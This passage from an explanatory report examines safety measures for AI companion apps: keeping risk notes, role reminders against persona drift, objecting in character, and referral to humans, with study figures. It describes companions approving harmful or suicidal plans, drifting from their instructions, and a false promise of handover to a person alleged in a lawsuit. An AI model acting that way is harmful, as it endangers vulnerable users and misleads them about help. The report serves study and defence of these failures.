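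Cutting history can also cause a companion to miss a plan it should refuse, because the cut may remove the one message that explains a veiled plan. It may be better to remove affectionate and approving text but keep any record of danger. For example, the app might delete hundreds of declarations of love but keep a note that the user talked about suicide in March.

OpenAI introduced something close to the second half of this in May 2026. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI's evaluations rated their relevance at 4.93 out of 5 and their factual accuracy at 4.34. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user, such as a novelist, as a threat in later conversations.

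OpenAI reports that its May updates, which also included new training, improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the conversations or the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%.

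### Reminding the model of its role

An app can keep the history and repeat the model's instructions near the latest message. This mainly addresses erosion, though it could also reduce missed refusals if the reminder tells the model to check whether a story might be real. The reminder may not help a model that never learned to refuse.

The most detailed evidence is indirect, because it concerns simulated students. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, with 14 messages from the student. After every four messages, four models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the models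 had largely stopped portraying the assigned character.

| What the researchers added | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to follow the character description | 22–27% |
| The full character description again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the particular behaviours that had slipped | 87% |

Sending reminders only after the ratings showed drift worked no better overall than sending them at fixed points. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Their effects also seemed brief, since scores mostly held steady over stretches with a reminder and fell over stretches without one. Each reminder was in the context for only one reply.

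Restating a companion's character description could backfire if it calls for endless devotion, because the repetition might strengthen the tendency to approve. The study's strongest result suggests a more specific reminder, such as "He described a plan to hurt someone, and you have not objected", but this is an inference from symptoms of ADHD to refusals. Anthropic provides more direct support, reporting that safety instructions in its own app improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Activation capping has the same aim but limits activity inside the model instead of relying on text.

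### Objecting without leaving the character

If the companion has to drop its character for safety, the user may feel abandoned. Someone whose companion has called him "my love" for months could receive a prewritten hotline message when he confides that he wants to die. He might stop writing or learn to hide such thoughts. These reactions are plausible, but the tests described here used simulated users, so they can't show how a real person would react.

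CompanionSafe's 13 kinds of harm include a form of coldness called "disregard", which covers dismissing a user's distress or the importance of the relationship. The five safest models were not especially prone to it. They failed more often on the four relational harms (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) than on the other nine, at 9.5% against 6.4%, but infidelity accounts for nearly all of that difference. Without it, the relational average is about 6.5%. CompanionGuard was much worse at recognising disregard than infidelity, scoring 24 out of 100 on disregard and 76 on infidelity, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. An app that relied on it might block replies that approve of dangerous plans but miss cold ones.

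A model can evidently play a companion and still avoid most harmful replies. GPT-5.6 Luna avoided them in about 95% of the seven-turn conversations, even though its instructions contained only the character description. But the judge didn't check whether the model stayed in character, so some of the safe replies may have been abrupt.

Chail remembered Sarai's words about living, which suggests that an objection from a beloved character can matter to a user. But in the published messages, neither Sarai nor Dany corrected the fictional belief that made death attractive.

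It seems likely that a companion can keep its name, warmth and memory of the user while opposing a plan, but has to give up any part of the story that makes the plan attractive. For example, it might say, "I care what happens to you, and I don't want you to do this. I'm an AI, and dying won't bring you to me. Who could be with you tonight?" We don't know whether people in crisis respond better to this than to a neutral message, so the case for staying partly in character is an inference until a trial compares the two.

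OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do something similar with people who prefer it to human company. In OpenAI's sample reply, ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is glad they enjoy talking, and explains that it is there to add to what other people give them, not to replace those people. This conversation is much easier than one about a harmful plan, and ChatGPT doesn't have to play a romantic partner in it.

### Referral to a person

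A referral gives someone else a chance to help when the model fails, provided that the model or a checker notices the danger. It can be a hotline number, a message to a trusted contact or a review by the company's staff. It doesn't correct any of the four causes of a bad reply.

Real plans are rare, which limits how forceful an automatic referral can be. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a checker finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about 12% of the flagged users would have shown these signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives for this reason.

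Showing a user a hotline number he doesn't need does little harm. Calling his family or the police by mistake could reveal something private and make him less willing to confide in anyone, so a call needs stronger evidence, and preferably a trained person should read the exchange first. If there is an imminent threat to someone else, that person could die while others wait for certainty.

The published court claims don't measure how often referrals work, but if OpenAI's account of Raine's case is right, even frequent referrals may not be enough. An app should promise to hand a user over to a person only if one is available, as the false handover alleged in Shamblin's case illustrates. It should also not send an approving reply alongside a hotline number.
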